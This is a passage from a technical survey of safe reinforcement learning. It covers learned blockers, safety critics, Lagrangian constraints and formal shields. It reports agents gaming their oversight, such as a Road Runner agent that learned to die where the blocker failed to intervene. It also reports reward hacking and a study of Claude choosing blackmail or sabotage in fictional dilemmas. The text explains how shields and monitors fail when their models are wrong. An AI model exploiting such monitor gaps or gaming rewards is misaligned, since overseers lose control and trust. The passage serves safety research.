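Taking the most probable action did not solve the problem, so random choice was not the main cause. The attempts became rare only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoids the bottom of the screen, it gets no new experience of what happens there, while updates about the rest of the game keep changing the same network. The probability that the trained agent would take a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. When the probability was high, the agent was likely to try the action again soon and relearn the penalty.

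This is good evidence about one algorithm in one game, although the researchers measured attempts by the blocked agent instead of testing the penalised one directly. Still, it shows that a larger penalty would not have helped, because the penalty was already large enough and the agent did not retain what it had learned from it. Switching learning off preserves the avoidance, but the agent can then no longer learn from a hazard it meets later.

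The learned blocker did better, with no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong it also worked on agents with different designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker checks every action, so it doesn't rely on the agent remembering what to avoid.

Road Runner was harder. An agent can earn more in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others in the training data, and the blocker did not intervene. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

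The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's training data and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005, 50 times as high. Losing a life was already on the list, so the failure was a model gap, in which the blocker mispredicted when the agent would die. Training pushed the agent toward this gap because dying there earned it points.

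Human time was the other limit. In Pong, a person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Examples of rare hazards therefore take especially long to collect, and a hazard that nobody has thought of contributes no examples, however long the person watches.

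### A known hazard in a new place

Atari agents play the same game repeatedly. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether learned avoidance carries over to new environments. They trained agents in a limited number of environments until the agents stopped improving, then gave them one attempt at each of many new environments.

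The first environments were five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell and one goal. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and either ended the run. It received nothing if it ran out of time, which the researchers regarded as an acceptable failure. In the harder version, the agent saw only the cells around it and had to uncover the map as it went.

An ordinary Q-learning agent with a neural network still walked into lava in new grids after training on 1,000 others. Two changes reduced these catastrophes considerably, even with very few training grids. One was to train nine agents separately and average their estimates, so that a single agent's mistake counted for less. The other was to add a blocker, trained on the agent's own record of which actions had led into lava. With more than 100 training grids, though, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new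 grids than the ordinary agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many harmless moves.

The second test used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining five agents did little better than using one, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, another standard remedy, did worse. The researchers suspect that timing explains why the results differed from those in the grid, where catastrophe comes one step after the mistake. A CoinRun agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in mid-air, so a blocker that recognises danger only at the last step would act too late.

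Both tests concern a known hazard in a new place. The lava had the same effect in every environment, and the agent lost points for it throughout training. Only the layout changed, and that was enough to cause failures. More variety in training can fix this. Kenton and colleagues report that an earlier study achieved perfect generalisation in similar grids by training on 10,000 of them. But extra layouts teach the agent only about lava, not about other hazards.

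Later work has improved on these results with safety critics. A safety critic is a learned estimate like Q, except that it predicts harm instead of reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it as

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where I(s) is 1 if the agent has failed, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. The result is roughly the probability of a future failure, with distant failures counting for less. The agent learns this estimate in a setting where failures do little damage. In a new task it then rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and if no action passes, it takes the least risky one.

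Like a cost function, a safety critic keeps harm separate from reward, so designers can change the task and keep the critic. In simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had it learn to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of attempts while learning, and a robot without a critic fell about three times as often. The avoidance also carried over when the ground gave the feet more grip, which changed the dynamics. In every case, however, the harm was one the critic had already learned to predict. The paper's safety proof assumes that the earlier training covered every state and action that occurs later.

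Without that coverage, the critic's estimate may be worthless. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore trained a critic that also estimates the uncertainty caused by limited data, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the risk or the uncertainty is high. This reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% compared with an earlier recovery method, in two simulated tasks and one in which a real robot plugged in a USB stick. The critic still learned from labels for specific harms, such as collisions, toppled objects and excessive force.

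Performance in training is still a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. Policies that met their safety constraints during training often violated them on new patients. All the patients faced the same hazard, dangerous blood sugar, but their bodies responded differently. Several of the algorithms enforce constraints, so the problem isn't limited to reward penalties.

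### New kinds of hazard

Many recent tests in supposedly unfamiliar conditions change the layout but keep the same kind of hazard. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moves the goals and obstacles, and *SafeDojo* (2026) puts obstacles in new positions along a robot arm's path. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) goes a little further by replacing household furniture with densely packed cylinders and cubes. In that setting, a navigation policy succeeded in 88.1% of tasks before fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and 90.1% after. This suggests that avoidance can extend to obstacles that look different, but the gain from fine-tuning was small and the harm was still a collision.

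In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a new kind of hazard. They rearranged ordinary objects so that a normally harmless action caused an accident, for instance by putting something heavy on top of an object the robot was about to remove. Their safeguard was a learned blocker, a model trained on images, proposed actions and the consequences of those actions. To test it on unfamiliar hazards, they asked another AI model, which had no access to the training data or the list of traps, to devise new ones. They kept two. In one, opening a drawer made an object fall out of a gap, and in the other, pushing a door knocked something over.

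The robots' policies triggered these traps in 101 of 120 attempts without the blocker and in 29 with it. Success in safe scenes fell from 63% to 56% with the blocker. The blocker greatly reduced how often the policies triggered hazards it had not been trained on, but Liu and colleagues claim only that its effect carried over to new tasks. The door trap works like a type of trap in the training data, in which a moving part hits something in its path. The training data also included falling objects.

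It is also unclear how much the hazard training contributed. The blocker started as a general model of images and text, which had presumably already learned a good deal about falling objects. On the main set of traps, the same model without any hazard training reduced the trigger rate to about 26%, compared with 80% and 93% for two of the robot policies on their own. Training lowered it further, to about 7%. The paper doesn't report how the untrained model performed on the two new traps, so the improvement there could come more from general knowledge than from training on the listed hazards.

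The most relevant experiment with penalties is Shen's. Shen trained an agent on tasks in which it lost points for using more resources than it was allowed, then tested it on 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed while it was working. The agent completed 89% of the new tasks without a violation, compared with 53% for an agent trained on task reward alone. So avoidance learned from one kind of violation did carry over to another. But the instructions for each task stated its rules, in both training and testing. The agent may have learned to take written rules seriously, which would be valuable but would not help with a hazard that no rule mentions.

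In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, by contrast, penalties for one kind of cheating made another kind more common. But their model could practise the second kind throughout training and be rewarded for it. The result therefore shows the effect of rewarding a hazard that the penalties don't cover, rather than how the model would have behaved when it first met that hazard.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether penalties for known hazards protect against new kinds. Such a test would have to penalise an agent for several kinds of hazard and then expose it to another kind that neither its training nor its instructions had covered. For example, a robot vacuum might learn to avoid stairs, water and hot surfaces, and then meet a sleeping person. The test would also need a comparison with a robot trained without the penalties, because some caution could come from elsewhere,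 such as a tendency to stop at any obstacle. Until someone runs such a test, the protection is a plausible guess, and designers shouldn't rely on it, given how often avoidance fails when only the layout changes.

There is some evidence that what language models learn carries over better when training includes explanations as well as examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas, worked as well as the best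 of the sets built from cases like the test, and led to better behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model trained to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box. After training on examples alone, it boxed its answers to other questions 10% of the time, compared with 95% when each example also stated the rule. Replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence still raised the figure to 63%, so the rule's content can't account for the whole effect. Neither study compared penalties with constraints. Both relied mainly on training models to imitate written text, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward.

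## Lagrangian constraints when a hazard adds nothing to the cost

Lagrangian training replaces the fixed penalty with a multiplier, λ, that adjusts itself to keep the expected total cost, J_c(π), within the limit, d. It is named after the Lagrangian, an expression that combines these with the expected return, J(π), where λ can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

An imagined opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the limit, which is the solution to the constrained MDP.

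Training reverses the order and looks for the best policy at a given λ. The term λd is then a constant, so the agent only has to maximise J(π) − λJ_c(π). If cost is discounted like reward, this is the ordinary return for the reward

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

and any standard algorithm can maximise it. So the agent still loses points for harm during training, just as it does with a fixed penalty.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor give a widely used training loop in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), or RCPO. Each round has four steps:

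1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the reward and cost of every step.
2. A critic, a network that estimates returns, learns to predict the total of r − λc.
3. The program adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
4. The program compares the average cost with the limit and updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

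Suppose the limit is one fall per 100 runs, and a robot vacuum has fallen in four of the last 100. With a step size of η = 100, the multiplier rises by 100 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 3, so the penalty for each fall in the next round is three points higher. If the robot later falls only once per 200 runs, the multiplier drops by half a point per round.

The critic learns fastest and the multiplier changes slowest, so the policy has nearly adapted to one value of λ before the next arrives. Tessler and colleagues prove that the process then converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that training can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit but that no small change would make safer. *CSPO* (2026) points out that in practice, standard Lagrangian updates can overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it.

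### A limit instead of a price

A penalty had to exceed 200 points to deter the robot from the short cut past the stairs. A designer who sets a limit of one fall per 1,000 runs doesn't need to work out that number. As long as the robot takes the short cut every time, it falls too often, so the multiplier λ rises until it passes 200 and the robot goes the long way round.

Tessler and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties on six simulated robots, which had to move forward while using at most 25% torque on average, to spare their motors. A fixed weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimming robot, which used 32.8%. The same weight was too large for a running robot, the half-cheetah, whose reward fell from about 2,990 to just below zero. With an adaptive multiplier, the swimmer used 24% and kept most of its reward, while the half-cheetah used 26.7% and earned a reward of about 1,547.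 The half-cheetah and two other robots slightly exceeded the limit. In one of the six tasks, the robot trained with a fixed weight met the limit and earned more reward than with the adaptive multiplier.

Finding good penalty weights by trial and error gets harder as requirements are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement. Two of the 49 combinations for the first two requirements produced a character that met both and still played well, but none of the 343 combinations for all three requirements did. Their alternative gives each requirement its own multiplier and a cost that counts how often the behaviour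 occurs, so a designer can write the limit as a frequency, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time".

### Problems that no fixed weight solves

In some problems, even a perfect search would find no weights that work. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that patrols a base and two posts. From the base it must go to one of the posts, and from a post it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

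We can replace the requirements with a reward of 1 point for each step at the base, w₁ for each step at the first post and w₂ for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can, which is every other step. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that post forever. The coin-tossing policy is among the best only when both weights are exactly 1, but then every policy is, including one that never visits the second post. This is because an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, whereas a constrained MDP may need randomness.

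Lagrangian training copes with this by continually changing the policy. The weight on a neglected post, called a multiplier, rises until the agent goes there, then falls again. Over time, the agent spends the right share of its steps in each place, but its policy at any one moment is wrong, so a developer can't just stop training and release the latest policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by feeding the multipliers to the policy as an extra input and updating them while the agent is in use. In a larger test with four regions to watch, all 100 runs met every requirement.

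### When the cost function leaves the hazard out

An adaptive multiplier doesn't help if the cost function doesn't count the hazard. When a robot vacuum drives past a sleeping person and nobody has listed this as a harm, c is zero at every step. The term λc is then zero however large λ is, so the robot has no reason to keep away. The hazard doesn't change λ either, because λ depends only on recorded cost. This is why the robot in the three-route example still drove past the sleeper on half its runs under the constraint. The training log shows full compliance throughout. If listed harms are rare too, recorded cost stays below the limit, λ falls to zero and the agent trains on reward alone.

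The lists of constraints in common use are short. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, bases its costs on five types of violation: hitting obstacles or entering hazard zones, going too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with a restricted limb, and leaving the permitted area. An agent that avoids all five has a cost of zero, whatever else it does.

The training log looks different when the cost includes the hazard but the agent's model fails to predict it. Some agents learn partly from the predictions of a learned world model, which reduces the number of real trials they need. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of how this can fail. The agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0 or an unsafe action with reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is zero. The harm never appeared in the model's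 data, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. Training updates the multiplier λ from real costs, so λ rises every round. But the agent multiplies λ by the predicted costs when it compares actions, so the penalty stays at zero and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action while λ grows without bound.

An engineer could notice this, because the recorded cost stays above the limit and the multiplier climbs without changing the agent's behaviour. The same pattern appears when no policy can meet the limit, so it doesn't prove that the model is at fault, but it is a reason to investigate. An unlisted hazard doesn't produce this pattern, because it adds nothing to the recorded cost.

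Milder errors of this kind are common. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that constrained algorithms often exceed their limits by a wide margin during training, and they identify underestimates of future cost as a key reason. Their method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost in similar regions. This greatly reduced violations with little loss of reward. However, the method uses the original costs to identify unsafe states, so it misses any hazard those costs leave out.

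### What a limit on the average permits

A listed hazard can also do serious damage without breaking the limit. Suppose the cost function counts a scraped chair leg as 1 and a fall down the stairs as 100. A policy that scrapes one chair leg on every run has an expected cost of 1, and so does a policy that never scrapes anything but falls once in 100 runs. A limit of 1 permits either, so the agent will choose whichever cleans more.

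Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, consider four ways to constrain D, the total cost of a run. Applied to the two policies, with thresholds chosen for illustration, they give different answers:

| Constraint | Condition | One scrape per run | One fall per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[D] ≤ 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
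| Chance of exceeding the limit | P(D > 1) ≤ 0.05 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Expected excess over the limit | E[max(D − 1, 0)] ≤ 0.5 | Permitted | Ruled out |
| Worst case | D ≤ 1 in every run | Permitted | Ruled out |

The second constraint does not depend on how far a run exceeds the limit, so it would permit the fall even at a cost of 10,000. Unlisted harms add nothing to D, so they don't affect any of the four constraints.

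Jiang and colleagues also show that the weakness of fixed weights depends partly on what the agent can observe. They tell the agent how much cost it has already incurred on the current run, and penalise it only if the total goes over the limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the limit on every run. For a limit on expected cost, they prove that a large enough finite penalty keeps the agent within the limit, but they don't prove that the agent finds the best policy that meets it.

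In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that an expected cost above zero is acceptable for wear or battery use, but that the limit for catastrophic failure should be zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means the agent practically never causes a recorded harm.

Lagrangian training handles a cost limit of zero badly because the recorded cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but not fall. Wagner and colleagues note that such methods tend to produce unsafe agents when the weight on cost is small, and agents too cautious to do much of their task when it is large. Their own method requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest cost reduction available at that point, which leaves some room to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in problems with finitely many states, if any policy can.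 The method doesn't prevent harm during training, which they assume takes place in simulation.

A single budget also lets the agent trade one harm for another. The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues uses a cost function that combines low and high blood glucose in one number. When glucose is steady, a dangerously low reading of 50 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) has 3.4 times the cost of a reading of 230, which is too high. An agent can therefore offset one such low by avoiding a few highs. Somebody chose these weights to reflect a medical judgement that lows are more urgent, but the weights still determine how many highs offset a low. Separate limits, as in the method of Roy and colleagues, would prevent this trade.

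### After training ends

The policy is usually frozen once the robot is deployed, so the multiplier no longer affects it. If someone waxes the floor and the robot starts falling twice as often, the multiplier does not rise to increase the penalty for each fall.

A multiplier can keep working after release, as in the patrol example, and a recent method does this without retraining the network. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a component that predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, then reweight the policy's choices:

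new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(−λ ĉ(s, a))

The multiplier λ starts at zero, which leaves the policy unchanged, and is adjusted after each run depending on whether the observed cost was above or below the budget. A higher λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. In five simulated environments with hidden hazards or speed limits, the method had a lower average cost than the same policy without a multiplier, but earned less reward in four of them. It doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget, partly because it predicts only the cost of the next step. It also needs someone to measure cost while the agent is in use. An unlisted hazard adds nothing to that measurement, so the hazard can't raise λ above zero.

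### Eight algorithms and simulated patients with diabetes

In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues measured how well frozen policies perform when the dynamics change. Their agent advises a simulated patient on insulin doses and meals every five minutes. Insulin lowers blood glucose, food raises it, and the aim is to keep it between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The agent observes 14 quantities, including the glucose reading and the amount of insulin still active, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin.

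The study covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. In each of the nine groups, every algorithm trained on one patient and then, without further learning, advised nine others for seven simulated days. The table gives the average percentage of time in the healthy range and a clinical risk index that rises when glucose is too low or too high.

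| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
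| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Seven of the eight lost between 8 and 13 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. PCPO was the exception only because it had already failed on its training patient. Lagrangian methods did about as badly as CPO, which restricts each policy update directly, so the multiplier wasn't the main problem. All the policies had learned how one patient responds to insulin, and a dose that suits that patient can be too much for another.

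Training on one patient per group is a harsh test, which the researchers chose because data on individual patients is scarce. They didn't test whether training on more patients would narrow the gap, but it might, since training on more layouts helped the agents that had to avoid lava.

### A shield that predicts and a shield with fixed rules

Kwon and colleagues then added what they call a predictive shield to the frozen policies. It pairs each insulin dose the policy favours with every possible meal size and uses a learned model to forecast the patient's glucose. The model adjusts to each patient from recent readings, without retraining. If the forecast for an action drops below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes that action much less likely, whereas a shield in the strict sense would forbid it. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and calls for a snack, whatever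 the forecast.

The threshold is 80, not 70, to allow for forecasting errors. The paper proves that if the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high with a given probability, an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability throughout the forecast period. The proof doesn't establish how often forecasts are that accurate. On unseen test data, the model's average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to about 30 for children with type 1, so the proof offers little reassurance for at least the children.

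The shield still helped in most cases. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised time in range by 14 points for PPO-Lagrangian and by more than 13 for CPO. For comparison, the researchers built a shield from fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. It calls for a snack below 70, withholds insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose above 250 unless enough insulin is already active. The results for PPO-Lagrangian on unseen type 1 patients show the difference:

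| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.49 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.35 |
| Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.90 |

The fixed rules prevented lows, but they caused so many highs that the patients were worse off overall. The rules are based on the current reading, but insulin and food take time to act. Withholding insulin from a patient who is still digesting a meal can send glucose too high later. A forced dose may then overshoot and cause a low, which triggers a snack and another high. The fixed rules worsened the risk index in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight algorithms and three types of diabetes.

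The remaining case was PCPO on type 2 patients without a pump, where the fixed rules also beat the predictive shield. The predictive shield chooses among the actions the policy favours, so it can't help much when the policy favours bad ones. It made almost no difference to PCPO or CUP on type 1 patients either. Without a pump, it raised time in range by less than a percentage point for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Glucose also swung more widely for those two and for PPO-Lagrangian, probably because emergency snacks raise it abruptly.

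The researchers also tested patients who followed only some of the advice. At 50% compliance, the shield still added about 5 points for PPO-Lagrangian. This figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the best of four shield strengths for each algorithm.

Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the shield's forecasts, and that people may rely on the shield too much. The simulation was easier than real use because the agent was given the time and size of the next meal. A real patient who eats without telling the device creates a disturbance that can't be predicted from the device's recent readings.

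The study tested changed dynamics rather than a new kind of harm, since both the cost function and the shield covered dangerous glucose levels from the start. If the agent kept glucose in range by recommending so many snacks that patients gained weight, the glucose cost would stay low and the shield would not intervene.

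## Shields computed from a formal specification

Unlike the fixed rules in the diabetes study, a shield in the strict sense computes later consequences in advance, using a formal specification of what must never happen and a finite model of how the world can respond.

Designers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". The robot vacuum's rule is simply G(not on the stairs). Alshiekh and colleagues give a longer example about a 100-litre hot-water tank. To limit wear on its valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds:

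G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → XX closed ∧ XXX closed)
∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. These are all safety properties, which means any violation happens at a definite moment. "The robot returns to its dock within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, but "the robot eventually returns" is not, because however long the robot has been away, it might still come back.

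In the model of the tank, an open valve lets in one to two litres per second, while up to one litre per second flows out. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres while nothing flows out. The algorithm derives this limit, which is not in the specification, by working backwards from an overflow.

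### Working backwards on a small grid

Suppose the robot vacuum is driving straight down a hall towards the stairs, at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 tiles per step. At each step it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by at most one, and it then moves at the new speed. Whenever it moves, it may also slide one tile further on a loose rug. The state is its speed and its distance from the stairs, which is 1 on the last tile before them.

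The algorithm treats this as a game in which the robot picks the action and an opponent decides whether the robot slides. The algorithm first marks every state in which the robot has fallen. In each round, it then marks any state from which the opponent can force the robot into a marked state, whatever action the robot picks. It stops when a round marks no new states, and the unmarked states form the safe set.

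| Speed | 1 tile away | 2 tiles | 3 tiles | 4 tiles | 5 tiles | 6 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 | Safe |
| 2 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A robot moving at speed 2, two tiles from the stairs, moves one tile even if it brakes, and a slide takes it over the edge, so round 1 marks this state. Round 2 marks the states where the robot is moving at speed 3, four or five tiles from the stairs, because braking there can leave it at speed 2 with two tiles or fewer to go. Round 3 marks no new states.

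The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in the safe set. At speed 2 and five tiles from the stairs, the robot may brake but not hold its speed, because a slide would leave it two tiles away and still at speed 2.

### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the agent starts in the safe set and the environment does only what the model allows, such a shield ensures that the specification holds at every step, during and after training, and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the run so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns or what its reward is.

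A worst-case shield doesn't need probabilities. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) compute shields from a model that lists only which transitions are possible. They warn that a shielded agent may break its specification if this list doesn't match the real environment. Könighofer and colleagues likewise point out that any shield's guarantees are relative to its model. A shield can't prevent harm that depends on something the model leaves out.

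Suppose the floor is waxed, so the robot can slide two tiles instead of one. The shield still classifies speed 3 at six tiles from the stairs as safe. But if the robot brakes there, it may move four tiles, which leaves it two tiles from the stairs at speed 2, and braking again may not keep it from falling. The theorem still holds because it applies only to the unwaxed floor.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield would then stop protecting the robot. Their game counts any run that departs from the model as won by the agent, which makes sense for the proof because it only has to cover environments that fit the model. The model rules out a move of four tiles, so such a move puts the shield into what they call a "paradise state", where it permits every action, including accelerating towards the stairs. They note that such a departure proves the model wrong, so designers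 could use it to trigger an alarm instead.

### Small risks that add up

Ruling out every possible fall can rule out too much. If brakes fail once in a million uses, a worst-case model has to either ignore this or assume that they can fail every time, in which case hardly any moving robot is safe. A probabilistic shield therefore tolerates a small risk, ε, within a fixed number of steps, h. It computes the risk of each action as

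risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1)

where the sum is over the possible next states, and V(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. If s′ is itself unsafe, V is 1. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most ε. The limit on the number of steps is necessary because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the robot runs the risk for ever. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

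Suppose the robot slides on one move in ten. When it brakes at speed 3, five tiles from the stairs, it falls only if it slides twice in a row, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The worst-case shield would never have let the robot reach this state, but a probabilistic shield with ε = 0.05 allows it.

This check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield doesn't enforce this. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example where the specification allows a total risk of 10%. At each step, the agent chooses between an action with no risk and one with a 10% risk of harm. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the agent could avoid all risk afterwards. If the agent is unharmed, the shield permits the risky action at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes it every time comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴,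 or about 34%, although every action passed the check.

The shield could record past risks and stop permitting new ones once their total reaches the limit. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this because it is hard to compute and penalises the agent for risks that turned out well. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield, including one that keeps such a record, can always both keep total risk within the limit and allow every policy that does so.

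Their proof uses an example that can be restated with a robot. A coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms, each of which has a safe action and a bad action that always causes a fall. The probability of a fall may not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room meets this limit exactly, but under a policy that takes it in both, the robot always falls. The shield can't tell these policies apart when the robot takes the bad action, because it has no information about what the robot would have done in the other room. If the shield permits the bad action in both rooms, the risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the action in either room, it also blocks a policy that meets the limit.

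Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep the total risk within the limit but may block some acceptable policies. Such a shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices the agent tried to make, as long as even the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In a simulated power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, an agent that ignored safety had a 48% chance of draining its battery. An older type of shield, which checks each action separately, blocked none of its actions, so the risk stayed at 48%. The new shield reduced the risk to 1%. In a drone task with a limit of 20%, it allowed 54% of the agent's choices, compared with 21% for a shield that allowed no avoidable risk. But computing this shield requires knowing every probability in the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields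 can violate their safety limits when they treat estimated probabilities as exact.

### A list of safe actions or a replacement

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, but the learning algorithm has to be able to accept such a list. A shield that replaces unsafe actions works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that is already trained. The simplest version substitutes a fixed action that keeps the agent in the safe set. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one.

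When a shield replaces an agent's action, learning becomes more complicated because the agent proposes one action but the reward comes from another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. The shield has to stay on after training in either case, because punishment may not eliminate unsafe proposals and giving them the replacement's reward doesn't discourage them. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that was carried out. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path.

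A shielded agent may never learn to avoid danger itself, which matters when it meets a hazard the shield's designers did not foresee. Könighofer and colleagues point out that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and a shield removes that experience. If the shield's model is wrong about the waxed floor, a robot that has never fallen has learned little caution.

### Two drone demonstrations

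Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of guarantee with a simulated delivery drone, using shields that list the allowed actions. In the first demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace, and the shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided during training and learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes.

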